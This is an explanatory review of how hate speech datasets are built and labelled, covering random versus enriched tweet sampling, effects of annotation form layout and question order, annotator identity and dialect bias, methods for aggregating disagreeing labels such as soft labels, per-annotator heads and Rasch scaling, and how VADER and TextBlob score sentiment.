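HateDay contains 20,000 random tweets from a single day for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. The share of hateful tweets ranges from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Because the tweets were chosen at random, these shares estimate how common hate was on Twitter that day. Keyword and enriched samples would need reweighting to give the same estimate. The drawback of random sampling is that it finds few hateful examples. The Kenyan sample has only 31, so finding or missing one of them changes a classifier's recall by about three percentage points.

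The 2026 follow-up uses a larger sample of 540,000 tweets from the same day. For each language or country, Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 tweets at random and another 15,000 with a probability proportional to likes, replies and shares. The random tweets show how common hate is, and the other 15,000 show what people engage with. Hate made up 0.29% of tweets on average across the eight languages, and 0.19% in English.

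The follow-up found 0.25%, well below HateDay's average of 0.7%, and much of the gap probably comes from the definition. The follow-up applies Twitter's own policy, which does not protect political groups. In HateDay's German sample, 1.0% of posts were hateful, and up to 66% of those were political hate. Removing them could leave about 0.34%, close to the follow-up's figure. Deciding which groups count as protected can therefore shrink the hate class by more than half, even when the sampling is sound.

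At the English rate of 0.19%, a builder would need about 750,000 random tweets to collect as many hate examples as the Davidson corpus has. With three annotators per tweet, that is more than two million judgments. It would be cheaper to train on an enriched sample and set aside a smaller random one for testing.

Tweets disappear over time, so it also matters when they are collected. The HateDay tweets come from a snapshot that captured each one about ten minutes after posting. When the follow-up team checked five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared through deletion or account suspension. Other tweets disappeared almost as often, so collecting late would not change the class shares much, but it would lose many of the rare examples. Datasets released as lists of tweet identifiers, including the follow-up, shrink in the same way, because anyone who downloads the text later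 gets only the tweets that are still online.

### How the layout changes the labels

People's answers also depend on the annotation instrument, which is the wording, order and layout of the questions. Survey researchers have known for decades that small changes in a questionnaire can change the answers, particularly when it asks for opinions. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether this also applies to hate speech labels in *Annotation Sensitivity*.

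Kern and colleagues took 3,000 tweets from the Davidson corpus, using the original votes to select both clear and disputed cases, and discarded the old labels. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All participants read the same tutorial, with definitions adapted from Davidson and colleagues, and could look up the definitions at any time. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and three people judged each tweet in each layout. Unlike the workers in 2017, participants could label a tweet both hateful and offensive, because Kern and colleagues considered exclusive classes too restrictive and too hard to apply.

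The layouts differed only in how they presented the two questions. One showed both on a single screen. Two others put the questions on separate screens for each tweet, one starting with the hate question and the other with the offence question. In the last two, annotators answered one question for all their tweets, then went through the tweets again for the other question. The table shows the share of judgments that included each label, and how well models trained on the labels from each layout performed.

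| Layout | Offensive labels | Hate labels | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 0.772 | 0.690 |
| Two screens per tweet, hate first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 0.792 | 0.704 |
| Two screens per tweet, offence first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 0.802 | 0.681 |
| All tweets for hate, then all for offence | 54.4% | 33.5% | 0.797 | 0.701 |
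| All tweets for offence, then all for hate | 59.0% | 31.8% | 0.794 | 0.696 |

The share labeled as hate speech was a quarter higher in the highest layout than in the lowest, although the tweets and definitions were the same. The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is also the most common design, because it needs the fewest clicks. It may produce fewer labels because annotators tick one box and move on, which survey researchers call satisficing, while separate screens make them answer both questions. These shares cannot be compared with the 5.8% in the Davidson corpus, because the sample deliberately included disputed tweets and annotators could choose both labels.

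Kern and colleagues also compared the majority labels that each tweet received in different layouts. Krippendorff's alpha between layouts was 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive labels but only 0.48 to 0.60 for hate, so a tweet labeled as hate in one version of the dataset may well not be labeled as hate in another.

The layout explains only part of that disagreement. Each majority label comes from three people, and different people judged the tweets in each layout, so two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed on some tweets. The experiment did not repeat a layout with a second group to measure this. Random assignment makes the differences in label shares good evidence that the layout affected the labels, but the alpha values reflect both the layout and ordinary differences between annotators.

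#### What happened to the models

The team then trained BERT, a widely used language model, separately on each version. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, kept all three judgments per tweet, and averaged the results of ten runs. The test judgments came from all five layouts. The accuracy in the table is balanced accuracy, which is the average of the model's accuracy on judgments with the label and its accuracy on judgments without it. Random guessing would give 0.5.

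The model trained on the single-screen labels did worst on offensive language. The model trained on labels from annotators who were asked about offence first, on separate screens, did worst on hate. The differences were small, at most three percentage points, and models did not do better when their training and test labels came from the same layout. Models needed more examples to learn to detect hate when annotators had labelled all their tweets for offence first.

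The models' hate predictions agreed with each other more than the majority labels had, with an alpha of 0.75 to 0.84. This suggests that training evened out some of the differences between individual annotators. The five models still gave noticeably different answers after training on the same tweets, which is a reason for caution.

#### The order of questions and tweets

Beck and colleagues tested the order of questions in *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (2022). According to slides by Eckman, Beck and colleagues, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (2022), 1,007 annotators labelled only 20 tweets from the Davidson corpus. Kern and colleagues report the results. With both questions on one screen, annotators found hate in 41.3% of cases and offensive language in 40.0%. With the questions on separate screens, the shares were 46.6% and 35.4% when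 the hate question came first, and 39.3% and 33.8% when it came second.

In both experiments, annotators marked more tweets as hate speech when the hate question came first. The difference was 7.3 points in the 2022 test and less than two points in each of the 2023 comparisons. Neither experiment tested why, but perhaps annotators who see the hate question first use it to express disapproval, while those who have already marked the tweet as offensive may feel less need to. Question order had no consistent effect on the share of tweets marked offensive. Putting the offence question first slightly lowered that share in 2022, made almost no difference on separate screens in 2023, and raised it by 4.6 points when annotators worked through all the tweets for one question at a time. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the second pass.

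An abstract for the 2024 *Conference on Foundations and Advances of Machine Learning in Official Statistics*, hosted by Germany's statistics office, Destatis, reports that annotators in all five layouts were less likely to apply either label to tweets that came later in a batch. Tiredness could explain this too. If everyone sees the tweets in the same order, the last ones will look milder than they are.

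Question order also matters when annotators rate sentiment. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators answer the sentiment question before the one about identity groups, so every comment gets a sentiment rating that the detailed questions about hate can't influence. The sentiment rating could still influence the answers about hate, since someone who has just called a comment very negative may be more willing to call it hateful. A correlation between the two answers could then come partly from the order of the questions.

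### Who the annotators are

Workers in the United States labeled the Measuring Hate Speech corpus through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform. More than 80% were White, 85% were straight and 42% were Christian (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022, *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus*). Annotators' identities can affect the labels. Sachdeva, Barreto and von Vacano (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about groups they belonged to. A corpus with few Muslim annotators, for example, may record less hate against Muslims than Muslims would see.

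*Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* examines which parts of a comment's meaning are associated with higher hate ratings from annotators of different races. It warns against treating the differences as fixed traits of racial groups or individual annotators. This warning is sensible, and it also means a builder can't correct a dataset simply by adding a fixed amount to one group's ratings.

Annotators' attitudes may affect their labels as much as their identity does. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes earlier research in which people more prejudiced against Black people were less inclined to see speech against Black people as a hate crime and more inclined to defend it as free speech. In their own study of 170 annotators, Sang and Stanton found that age and personality were related to how people judged hate speech. Their survey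 used only one hateful post and one neutral post, so the result may not hold for other kinds of hate.

Some disagreement has nothing to do with annotators' backgrounds, and recruiting a more diverse group won't fix it, because people also contradict themselves. In an experiment described in *Temporal and second language influence on intra-annotator agreement and stability*, annotators labelled posts again after some time and agreed with their own earlier labels significantly less than builders usually assume.

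#### Dialect

Annotators can also mistake an unfamiliar way of speaking for rudeness. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English correlate with toxicity labels in several widely used datasets, and that models trained on those datasets repeat the bias. They also told some annotators that a tweet was probably written in African American English, or that its author was probably Black. These annotators were significantly less likely to call the tweet offensive than annotators who saw only the text.

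This change to the labelling task is easy to make, and it shows that part of the bias comes from missing context. However, someone has to guess the dialect from the text, and the guess can be wrong. Annotators may also excuse a real insult because it is in dialect. Recruiting annotators who speak the dialect would address the cause more directly, although they may disagree with one another about which words are acceptable.

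The Measuring Hate Speech team gave annotators a different kind of context by underlining known slurs and adding a note on which group each word might insult. This helps people who would otherwise overlook an obscure slur. It could also make a friendly or reclaimed use look worse than it is, especially to an annotator who doesn't know the dialect.

#### Sexist insults

Davidson's workers tended to treat sexist terms as merely offensive, which has a large effect because of how the team collected the tweets. The offensive class is so large that if clearer instructions moved a tenth of it to hate, the hate class would more than double. Nobody knows how many tweets should move, but annotators who have no rule for such words will judge them by what they consider normal.

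### Strict guidelines or free judgment?

Builders can try to suppress these differences or record them. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger and colleagues (2022) call these approaches prescriptive and descriptive. Under prescriptive annotation, people apply detailed rules even when they disagree with them, which suits a dataset meant to train a model on one policy. Under descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions, which suits research into how opinions differ. Röttger and colleagues argue that builders should openly choose one approach, because a dataset that mixes the two serves neither purpose well.

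The Davidson corpus seems to be such a mixture. Workers received a definition but still had to judge the author's intention, and their treatment of sexist terms suggests that many relied on their own standards. A definition alone often isn't enough to make annotators agree. Sang and Stanton describe a study in which annotators who saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct moved their opinions partly towards it, but their agreement was still very low (alpha of 0.29).

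HateDay took a strict approach that required much more work. Annotators practised on sets of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7 before starting on the real sample. For the 2026 follow-up, the team also hid four known positive examples in each set of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole set back if an annotator missed any. The first author then reviewed every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful.

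Even so, kappa in the follow-up was only 0.50 overall and 0.42 for English, close to the rough estimate of 0.4 for the Davidson corpus, although the two aren't strictly comparable because their class shares are so different. Strict guidelines do not seem to have made the boundary obvious, even to trained native speakers. But they do make wrong labels easier to identify, because a reviewer can check them against a written rule.

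The strict approach has its own risks. Only three people labelled each language or country, and one person checked all the posts that might be hate speech, so if that person misread the rules, the entire class could be affected. The rules may also be bad. If they omit attacks on a group, careful annotators will consistently ignore those attacks, and high agreement will make the labels look better than they are.

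Strict labelling guidelines are usually better for a moderation tool, because its decisions shouldn't depend on who labelled the training data. A study of whether negative sentiment separates hate speech from offensive language can also reasonably let annotators use their own judgment, provided the researchers keep every individual answer and know something about who gave it.

### Decisions to make before labelling starts

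Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *The Science of Data Collection* that most machine learning researchers have no training in collecting data from people. Many of the problems above are much cheaper to prevent than to fix, because a builder who finds them later may have to pay for all the labels again.

The builder should first decide what the labels are for, since that determines both the sample and the guidelines. The documentation should give the search terms or selection model, each post's probability of being chosen, and the dates of posting and collection. The builder should also budget from the start for a separate random sample for testing.

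The guidelines need rules for the cases annotators are most likely to label differently: sexist swear words, reclaimed slurs, quoted hate, political groups, and polite calls to exclude people. It also helps to ask annotators whom each post is about. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, annotators agreed more about which group a comment concerned than about how hateful it was. Alpha was above 0.60 for every type of target except age, but below 0.5 for all ten questions about the content. Recording the target therefore gives later researchers a firmer basis for checking the hate labels.

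Asking about hate and offence separately seems preferable to asking about both on one screen, although no layout has been shown to give the correct proportion of hate labels. A builder can try two layouts on a few hundred posts and see how much the labels change. Each annotator should see the posts in a different random order and in short batches. If sentiment is also being labelled, it is safer to have different people label it, so that judgments about sentiment and about hate or offence can't influence each other.

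The released data should include each annotator's answers, the layout of the labeling form, the position of each post in its batch, and any background information the annotators agreed to share. Screenshots of the form are easy to save and show details that a written description often leaves out, such as which button came first.

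## Turning disagreeing judgments into labels

Suppose three people judge the post "Women like her are too thick to be allowed near a car". Two call it hate and one calls it offensive. A classifier needs a definite training target, so whoever builds the dataset has to decide how to handle the disagreement. The table shows four ways to do this.

| Method | What the classifier learns from this post | What the dataset must record |
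|---|---|---|
| Majority label | Hate | The winning class |
| Soft label | 0.67 hate, 0.33 offensive | The number of votes for each class |
| One output per annotator | Anna and Ben say hate, Carla says offensive | Who cast each vote |
| Measurement scale | A score, adjusted for how readily each person calls posts hateful | Who gave each answer, usually to several graded questions |

The Davidson corpus records vote counts but not who cast the votes, so it supports only majority and soft labels.

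### Majority labels and soft labels

Majority labels are easy to produce and use, but they make a 2-1 vote look the same as a 3-0 vote. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that they can also contradict each other. Different people judge different posts, so two posts with the same insulting phrase can get opposite labels only because of who judged them.

Dataset builders also need a rule for when no label wins the vote, and that rule can change the size of the classes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of African-language datasets in which some posts had four annotators. In five of the languages, a post was labeled hate if two annotators chose hate and the other two agreed on a different label.

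A soft label keeps the share of votes for each class. During training, the classifier gives each class a probability, and a loss function measures how far these probabilities are from the target. One common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ *q<sub>c</sub>* log(*q<sub>c</sub>* / *p<sub>c</sub>*),

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the share of votes for class *c* and *p<sub>c</sub>* is the classifier's probability for it. For the post about the driver, the loss is 0 if the classifier gives hate 0.67 and offensive 0.33. It is about 0.91 if the classifier gives them 0.99 and 0.01. With the majority label as the target, the confident answer is nearly perfect (a loss of 0.01), and the cautious one costs 0.40.

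Hate still ranks first in both answers. Soft labels mainly make a classifier less confident about disputed posts, so a test that only counts correct classifications may show no benefit.

Three votes are also a very small sample. If half of all annotators would call a post hate and half would call it offensive, three of them would still agree unanimously a quarter of the time. If 80% would call it hate, most of the three would disagree with that label about 10% of the time. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) warn in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* that with three annotators, shares such as 0.33 and 0.66 are common because of arithmetic and may not reflect real differences between posts.

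One remedy is to pull the vote shares towards 0.5. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, turns *k* votes out of *N* into (*k* + 1) / (*N* + 2). Two votes out of three become 0.60 instead of 0.67, and three out of three become 0.80 instead of 1, so even a unanimous vote leaves some doubt.

The study also uses the Dawid–Skene method (1979), which takes account of who cast each vote. It starts with provisional labels and uses them to estimate how often each annotator mistakes one class for another. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to the annotators it estimates are more accurate, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. This works well when some annotators are careless. But the method assumes that every post has one true class, so it counts an annotator's consistently stricter definition of hate speech as error.

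### One output per annotator

Davani and colleagues instead predict each annotator's label. A shared language model processes the post, and a separate output layer for each annotator, called a head, is trained only on that person's labels. A vote across the heads' predictions determines the final class.

They tested this on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled as hate speech or not. The shared model's F1 score for hate was 59.5%, compared with 57.3% for a model trained on majority labels, and it took only slightly longer to train. Eighteen separate models took about seven times as long to train as the shared one and reached 53.5%.

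The method needs many labels from each annotator. The Gab annotators had labelled about 4,800 posts each on average. Davani and colleagues also tested it on an emotion dataset with 82 annotators, some of whom had labelled fewer than 100 posts. On that dataset, the heads outperformed training on majority labels for only two of six emotions. When the team kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four, although the differences were small.

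For datasets with many annotators, Belay and colleagues calculate kappa for each pair of annotators on the posts both have labelled, group people who tend to agree, and train one output per group. Across 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech, they report that this compromise gives better results than either majority labels or individual annotators. The grouping is probably less reliable when annotators share few posts, because two people can easily agree on a handful by chance.

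Soft labels and separate outputs also suit different tasks. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), the report on a research competition about annotator disagreement, describes separate tasks for predicting how the votes on a post divide and for predicting how a particular annotator votes. A model could correctly predict that a third of people will object to a joke without being able to predict which people will object.

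### Where HateXplain's annotators disagree

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is a widely used dataset that includes each worker's vote on whether a post is hate, offensive or normal. The team collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab by searching for listed terms, and three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers labelled each post. The team had tested 621 workers and kept 253, but Krippendorff's alpha was still only 0.46. On 919 posts, the three workers each chose a different class, and the team left these posts out of its analysis.

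In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined where the votes split. The table shows their results for the test set.

| Majority label | Posts | Posts with a split vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 594 | 300 | 50.5% |
| Offensive | 548 | 372 | 67.9% |
| Normal | 782 | 278 | 35.5% |
| All | 1,924 | 950 | 49.4% |

Of the 950 disputed posts, 405 (42.6%) received only hate and offensive votes. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that disagreement concentrates at the border between hate and offence, and that annotators probably have different thresholds for hate.

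The paper gives the size of the test set as 1,892, but the class counts add up to 1,924. The second figure is almost certainly right, because it is a tenth of the posts with a majority label and reproduces the paper's chi-square statistic of 135.2. The percentages are therefore still valid. The abstract cites that statistic as evidence that disagreement is concentrated at the border between hate and offence, but it only tests whether the three classes have different rates of disagreement.

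The figures also allow a fuller breakdown. With the three-way splits gone, every remaining disputed post has a 2-1 vote.

| Votes | Posts | Share of disputed posts |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and offensive only | 405 | 42.6% |
| One normal vote, with a hate or offensive majority | 267 | 28.1% |
| Two normal votes | 278 | 29.3% |

In 57.4% of the disputes, at least one annotator saw nothing abusive in the post. Annotators therefore disagreed more often about whether a post was abusive than about which kind of abuse it was. Many disputes were still about hate versus offence, and merging those two classes would reduce the share of disputed test posts from 49% to 28%.

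The high rate of split votes on offensive posts is weaker evidence of differing thresholds than it looks, because the offensive class lies between the other two and mistakes can go either way. Suppose all annotators share the same thresholds, but each has a 15% chance of mistakenly moving a post into each neighbouring class. A clearly hateful or normal post has one neighbouring class, so each annotator labels it correctly 85% of the time, and about 38% of such posts get a split vote. An offensive post has two, so each annotator labels it correctly only 70% of the time, and 65% of such posts get a split vote, which is close to the real 67.9%.

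### Accuracy on disputed posts

Muhumuza and colleagues then trained BERT on HateXplain in three ways and scored each version against the majority labels. The last column gives the average probability the model assigned to its wrong answers on posts with only hate and offensive votes.

| Training method | Agreed posts | All disputed posts | Disputed posts labelled offensive | Confidence when wrong |
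|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 45.4% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 46.2% | 0.65 |
| One output per annotator | 82.6% | 54.5% | 24.5% | 0.50 |

Overall accuracy was about 69% in all three cases, which hides a gap of 22 to 28 points between agreed and disputed posts.

Some of that gap is unavoidable. An annotator picked at random from the three would match the majority label on every post where all three agreed, but on only two-thirds of the disputed ones, so the 58% on disputed posts is better compared with 67% than with 100%. On disputed posts, the model trained on majority labels gave the outvoted annotator's label 29% of the time, which accounts for about seven in ten of its mistakes.

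The lack of improvement from soft labels is unsurprising, because accuracy only checks the top-ranked class. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) also measured how closely predictions matched the annotators' votes. They used 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments, each labelled for sexism by three native speakers of the relevant dialect. Soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones, while macro-F1 hardly changed. The value of soft labels to a moderation team therefore depends on which of these comments it cares about more.

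The per-annotator model did much worse on offensive posts, but the published figures imply that its accuracy on disputed posts with a normal majority rose from about 57% to 71%. It also did slightly better on disputed hate posts. It seems to have predicted "offensive", the class between normal and hate, less often.

This was also a hard test for the method. Muhumuza and colleagues trained heads for 106 annotators, some on as few as 50 posts. They averaged the heads' probabilities and credited this rule to Davani and colleagues, who actually used voting. Averaging may be part of the reason the model did so badly on the middle class. The model also combined predictions for all 106 annotators, while each label came from only three, so even if it predicted every annotator perfectly, its combined result would sometimes differ from the label.

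Lower confidence on wrong answers could still be useful if the model stays more confident when it is right, because a platform could then send uncertain posts to a human. Davani and colleagues found this difference on the Gab posts, where disagreement among the heads, on a scale from 0 to 0.25, averaged 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for wrong ones. But Bazaid and Zubiaga found that neither soft labels nor separate outputs reliably identified contested comments. Zhang and Çöltekin predicted disagreement from the text only moderately well, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.45 on three datasets. A team that wants to choose posts this way should test the method on its own data first.

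### Different thresholds or mistakes?

Muhumuza and colleagues' best evidence for differing thresholds comes from the words that HateXplain's annotators marked as reasons for a label. For each pair of annotators on a post with only hate and offensive votes, the researchers divided the number of words both marked by the number at least one marked. A result of 1 means the two annotators marked exactly the same words.

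Among pairs of people who chose different labels, 58% had an overlap of at least 0.5 in the words they marked, and some marked identical words. Average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference that was not statistically significant. If careless reading had caused the disagreement, people who chose different labels would probably have marked different words.

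The way Mathew and colleagues collected the marked words weakens this argument. Workers marked them after the vote, for posts with a hate or offensive majority, and were asked to justify the final class. Someone who had voted offensive may therefore have marked words to explain why the post was hate. The team could not always get the original annotators to do the marking, so a different person may have done it. Slurs also stand out to nearly everyone, so two people can mark the same slur even if one has misunderstood the definition of hate.

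Researchers have also found direct evidence of labelling mistakes. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a model whose answers differed from the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged the label to be the problem in 335 of them, which is 17% of the whole test set. Some posts labelled normal contained derogatory remarks about a group, and some labelled hate had no clear target.

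That figure is also uncertain. The reviewers examined only posts where the model's prediction differed from the label, so they could not find bad labels that the model had reproduced. Eilertsen and colleagues accept that some of the 335 may be legitimate disagreements. When they removed these posts, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.4%, but removing only posts counted as errors was bound to raise it.

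Inexperience can't explain all the disagreement. Sang and Stanton cite research in which two professional moderators judged the same comments and reached a kappa of only 0.46. Their own survey provides limited evidence about thresholds, although they conclude from it that older and younger people hold different beliefs about violent content and groundless accusations. Once their statistical test allowed for each person's overall view of the post, it found no significant difference between the age groups' average answers to individual questions. The groups did differ in how widely their answers scattered, but this could simply mean that one group answered less consistently.

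Both explanations are probably true of some posts in HateXplain, and three votes can't show which applies to a given post, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. The outvoted annotator may have a higher threshold for hate or may have misread a joke. The layout of the questions can also change the answer. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to see how the same person judges many posts. Someone with a high threshold will consistently give milder labels, while someone who makes random mistakes will err in both directions.

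### Estimating each rater's threshold

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus makes use of this consistency. Its annotators answered ten graded questions about a comment, including one about sentiment and others about insults, violence and genocide. In a later paper on the corpus, *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy and colleagues combine the answers into one score with a Rasch model. Such models come from educational testing, where they separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. The version used here also separates out the habits of the person giving the marks:

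log(*p<sub>nijk</sub>* / *p<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>*) = *θ<sub>n</sub>* − *δ<sub>i</sub>* − *α<sub>j</sub>* − *τ<sub>k</sub>*

- *p<sub>nijk</sub>* is the probability that rater *j* gives comment *n* answer *k* on question *i*, and *p<sub>nij(k−1)</sub>* is the probability of the next milder answer.
- *θ<sub>n</sub>* is the comment's hate score, which the team wants to find.
- *δ<sub>i</sub>* is the difficulty of the question. The higher it is, the more hateful a comment must be before raters choose the stronger answers.
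- *α<sub>j</sub>* is the rater's severity. The higher it is, the more it takes for this person to choose a hateful answer.
- *τ<sub>k</sub>* is the difficulty of the step from answer *k* − 1 to answer *k*.

"Severity" can be confusing because a high score in this corpus means more hate. A severe rater, like a strict examiner, rarely gives high scores, and is therefore lenient towards the comment.

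The left side of the equation is the log odds of the more hateful of two neighbouring answers. If it equals *x*, a rater who chooses one of those two answers picks the more hateful one with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). For a comment with *θ* = 1, a question with *δ* = 0.5, and a step with *τ* = 0, a rater with *α* = −1 has log odds of 1 − 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 0.82. A rater with *α* = +1 has log odds of 1 − 0.5 − 1 − 0 = −0.5, which gives 0.38. Under the model, these two raters will often disagree about the comment, and a hateful answer from the second is stronger evidence of a high *θ* than the same answer from the first.

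The model can estimate raters' severity only if the comments they rate overlap. If one group of raters gave low marks and shared no comments with other raters, nobody could tell whether the raters were severe or the comments mild. Kennedy and colleagues therefore gave each of their 11,143 raters 20 comments from the main pool and six from a shared reference set. They sent every comment in the pool to four raters and mixed the batches so that each person saw comments from across the range. This linked all the raters in a single network, directly or through others.

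#### How good are the scores?

Kennedy and colleagues report a reliability of 94%, which means that about 94% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between comments and 6% is measurement error. The ratio of real spread to error is therefore √(0.94 / 0.06), or about 3.96. A standard formula then gives the number of levels the scale can distinguish as (4 × 3.96 + 1) / 3, or about 5.6. This matches the five to six levels the team reports, but is fewer than the eight they had planned. Some neighbouring levels may be hard to separate. For instance, answers to the questions on violence and genocide had a correlation of 0.93.

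Reliability can be this high despite low agreement on individual questions because the Rasch model requires each rater to be consistent, even if raters give different answers. The team also removed raters whose answers suggested poor quality. Reliability is also higher because the sample deliberately ranges from supportive comments to calls for genocide. Among ordinary comments, most of which are neutral, real differences would be smaller, so the same measurement error would matter more.

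Kennedy and colleagues point out that reliable scores can still be biased, because raters may consistently share a mistaken view. The adjustment for severity removes differences between raters but can't correct a bias they all share. It also simplifies by giving each rater a single severity for all comments. Sachdeva and colleagues found that annotators were more likely to see elements of hate speech in comments about their own groups. A rater may be strict about insults to women and relaxed about insults to immigrants, and one value of *α* can't describe both.

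### Choosing a cut-off

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between hate and offence with a graded scale, for example from 1 to 5. They predict that annotators would disagree less at the border and that models would show a smaller gap between agreed and disputed posts. Nobody has tested this on HateXplain. People still disagree on graded scales. Zhang and Çöltekin found some disagreement on around 85% of about 106,000 comments rated for toxicity on five levels. But a scale distinguishes a small difference of opinion from a large one.

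An average can hide that difference again. Zhang and Çöltekin describe a tweet criticising men who use sexist names for their girlfriends. Three of five annotators rated it 0 (not offensive) and two rated it 2 (offensive). The average is 0.8, close to the middle rating, "maybe", which nobody chose. They measure this kind of split with an index, 2 × min(*P*<sub>low</sub>, *P*<sub>high</sub>) × (1 − *P*<sub>mid</sub>), where each *P* is the share of ratings in that part of the scale. The index is 0 if either end of the scale has no ratings and 1 if the annotators split evenly between the two ends. For this tweet it is also 0.8. Publishing the spread of ratings with the average would keep this information.

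A moderator still has to pick a cut-off score. A platform can set one for a warning and a higher one for removal, and change either without paying for new labels. But it has to defend each cut-off to users, and two comments with nearly the same score can end up on opposite sides of a cut-off.

Measurement error makes those borderline decisions unreliable. Scores for comments about people of colour have a standard deviation of 2.31, which, with a reliability of 94%, implies a typical error of about 2.31 × √0.06, or 0.57 points. With a cut-off of 0.5, a comment that scores 0.7 could easily belong below it. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a third of comments about people of colour lie within two typical errors of the cut-off. This is a rough estimate, since the error varies from comment to comment and the reliability applies to the whole corpus.

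For new comments, a platform would have to rely on predicted scores, which add their own error. Kennedy and colleagues trained a version of RoBERTa-large to predict the answers to the ten questions, then converted the predicted answers into a hate score. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the scores based on human ratings, but they were off by 0.85 points on average.

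## Measuring the sentiment of each class

Researchers need a sentiment score for every labelled post to test whether hateful posts are more negative than offensive ones. For thousands of tweets, they usually get the scores from a program that looks up words in a sentiment lexicon. Two teams have scored the Davidson corpus with different programs, VADER and TextBlob. The offensive class scored close to neutral in one team's results and almost level with the hate class in the other's.

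### How VADER scores a post

VADER is a free tool designed for social media. Each word in its lexicon has a value between -4 and +4. These values come from many people's ratings of each word out of context, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. For example, "like" has a value of +1.5 and "fun" has a value of +2.3, according to Laurie on a programming forum (*example of nltk s vader scoring text*).

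VADER then adjusts these values for the surrounding words and punctuation. The main rules are in Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, the version that comes with the Python library NLTK:

- A negation such as "not" or "don't" among the three preceding words multiplies the value by -0.74. "Not fun" is therefore worth -1.70, which is weaker than "fun" is positive.
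- An intensifier such as "very" or "really" moves the value 0.293 further from zero, and a softener such as "slightly" moves it 0.293 closer. The effect is 5% smaller if one word stands in between and 10% smaller if two do.
- A sentiment word in capitals gains 0.733 in strength, unless the whole post is in capitals.
- If the post contains "but", the values before it are halved and the values after it grow by half.
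- Each exclamation mark, up to a maximum of four, adds 0.292 to the strength of the total.

The sum of the adjusted values, *s*, can be any size. VADER converts it into a polarity between -1 and +1, which it calls the compound score:

*s* / √(*s*² + 15)

A sum of -1 becomes -0.25, a sum of -5 becomes -0.79 and a sum of -10 becomes -0.93. The first few insults in a tweet therefore lower its score much more than later ones. The square root is easy to overlook. Laurie left it out when checking a sentence with a sum of 3.8, and got 0.13 instead of VADER's 0.70.

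The table shows two invented posts scored by hand. One calls for excluding a religious group, which makes it hateful under most definitions, and the other is a mild personal insult.

| Step | "People of that religion are really not like us, send them all home" | "You're not fun, you muppet!" |
|---|---|---|
| Word with a value | like: +1.5 | fun: +2.3 |
| Negation | 1.5 × -0.74 = -1.11 | 2.3 × -0.74 = -1.70 |
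| Emphasis | "really": -1.11 - (0.95 × 0.293) = -1.39 | "!": -1.70 - 0.292 = -1.99 |
| Compound score | -1.39 / √(1.39² + 15) = -0.34 | -1.99 / √(1.99² + 15) = -0.46 |

The insult gets the lower score, although most people would consider the call for exclusion worse. That post scores as negative only because VADER treats "like", which means "similar to" here, as the verb. The words that make the post hateful, "religion" and "send them all home", don't affect the score, so the same sentence about people from the next village would also score -0.34. "Muppet" doesn't affect the score either.

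Some swearing doesn't make a post more negative. VADER's code treats "flipping", "frigging" and one form of the f-word as intensifiers like "very", with no value of their own, so "f***ing great" scores higher than "great". NLTK's documentation also lists a few slang phrases with fixed positive values, including "bad ass" (+1.5) and "the s***" (+3). VADER ignores words in hashtags unless the user removes the # sign first, so it would miss an insult that appears only in a hashtag.

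### How TextBlob differs

TextBlob is a general Python library for processing text. Besides polarity, it returns a subjectivity score from 0 for factual statements to 1 for personal opinions, as Wei, Gupta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Offensive Language and Hate Speech Detection with Deep Learning and Transfer Learning*.

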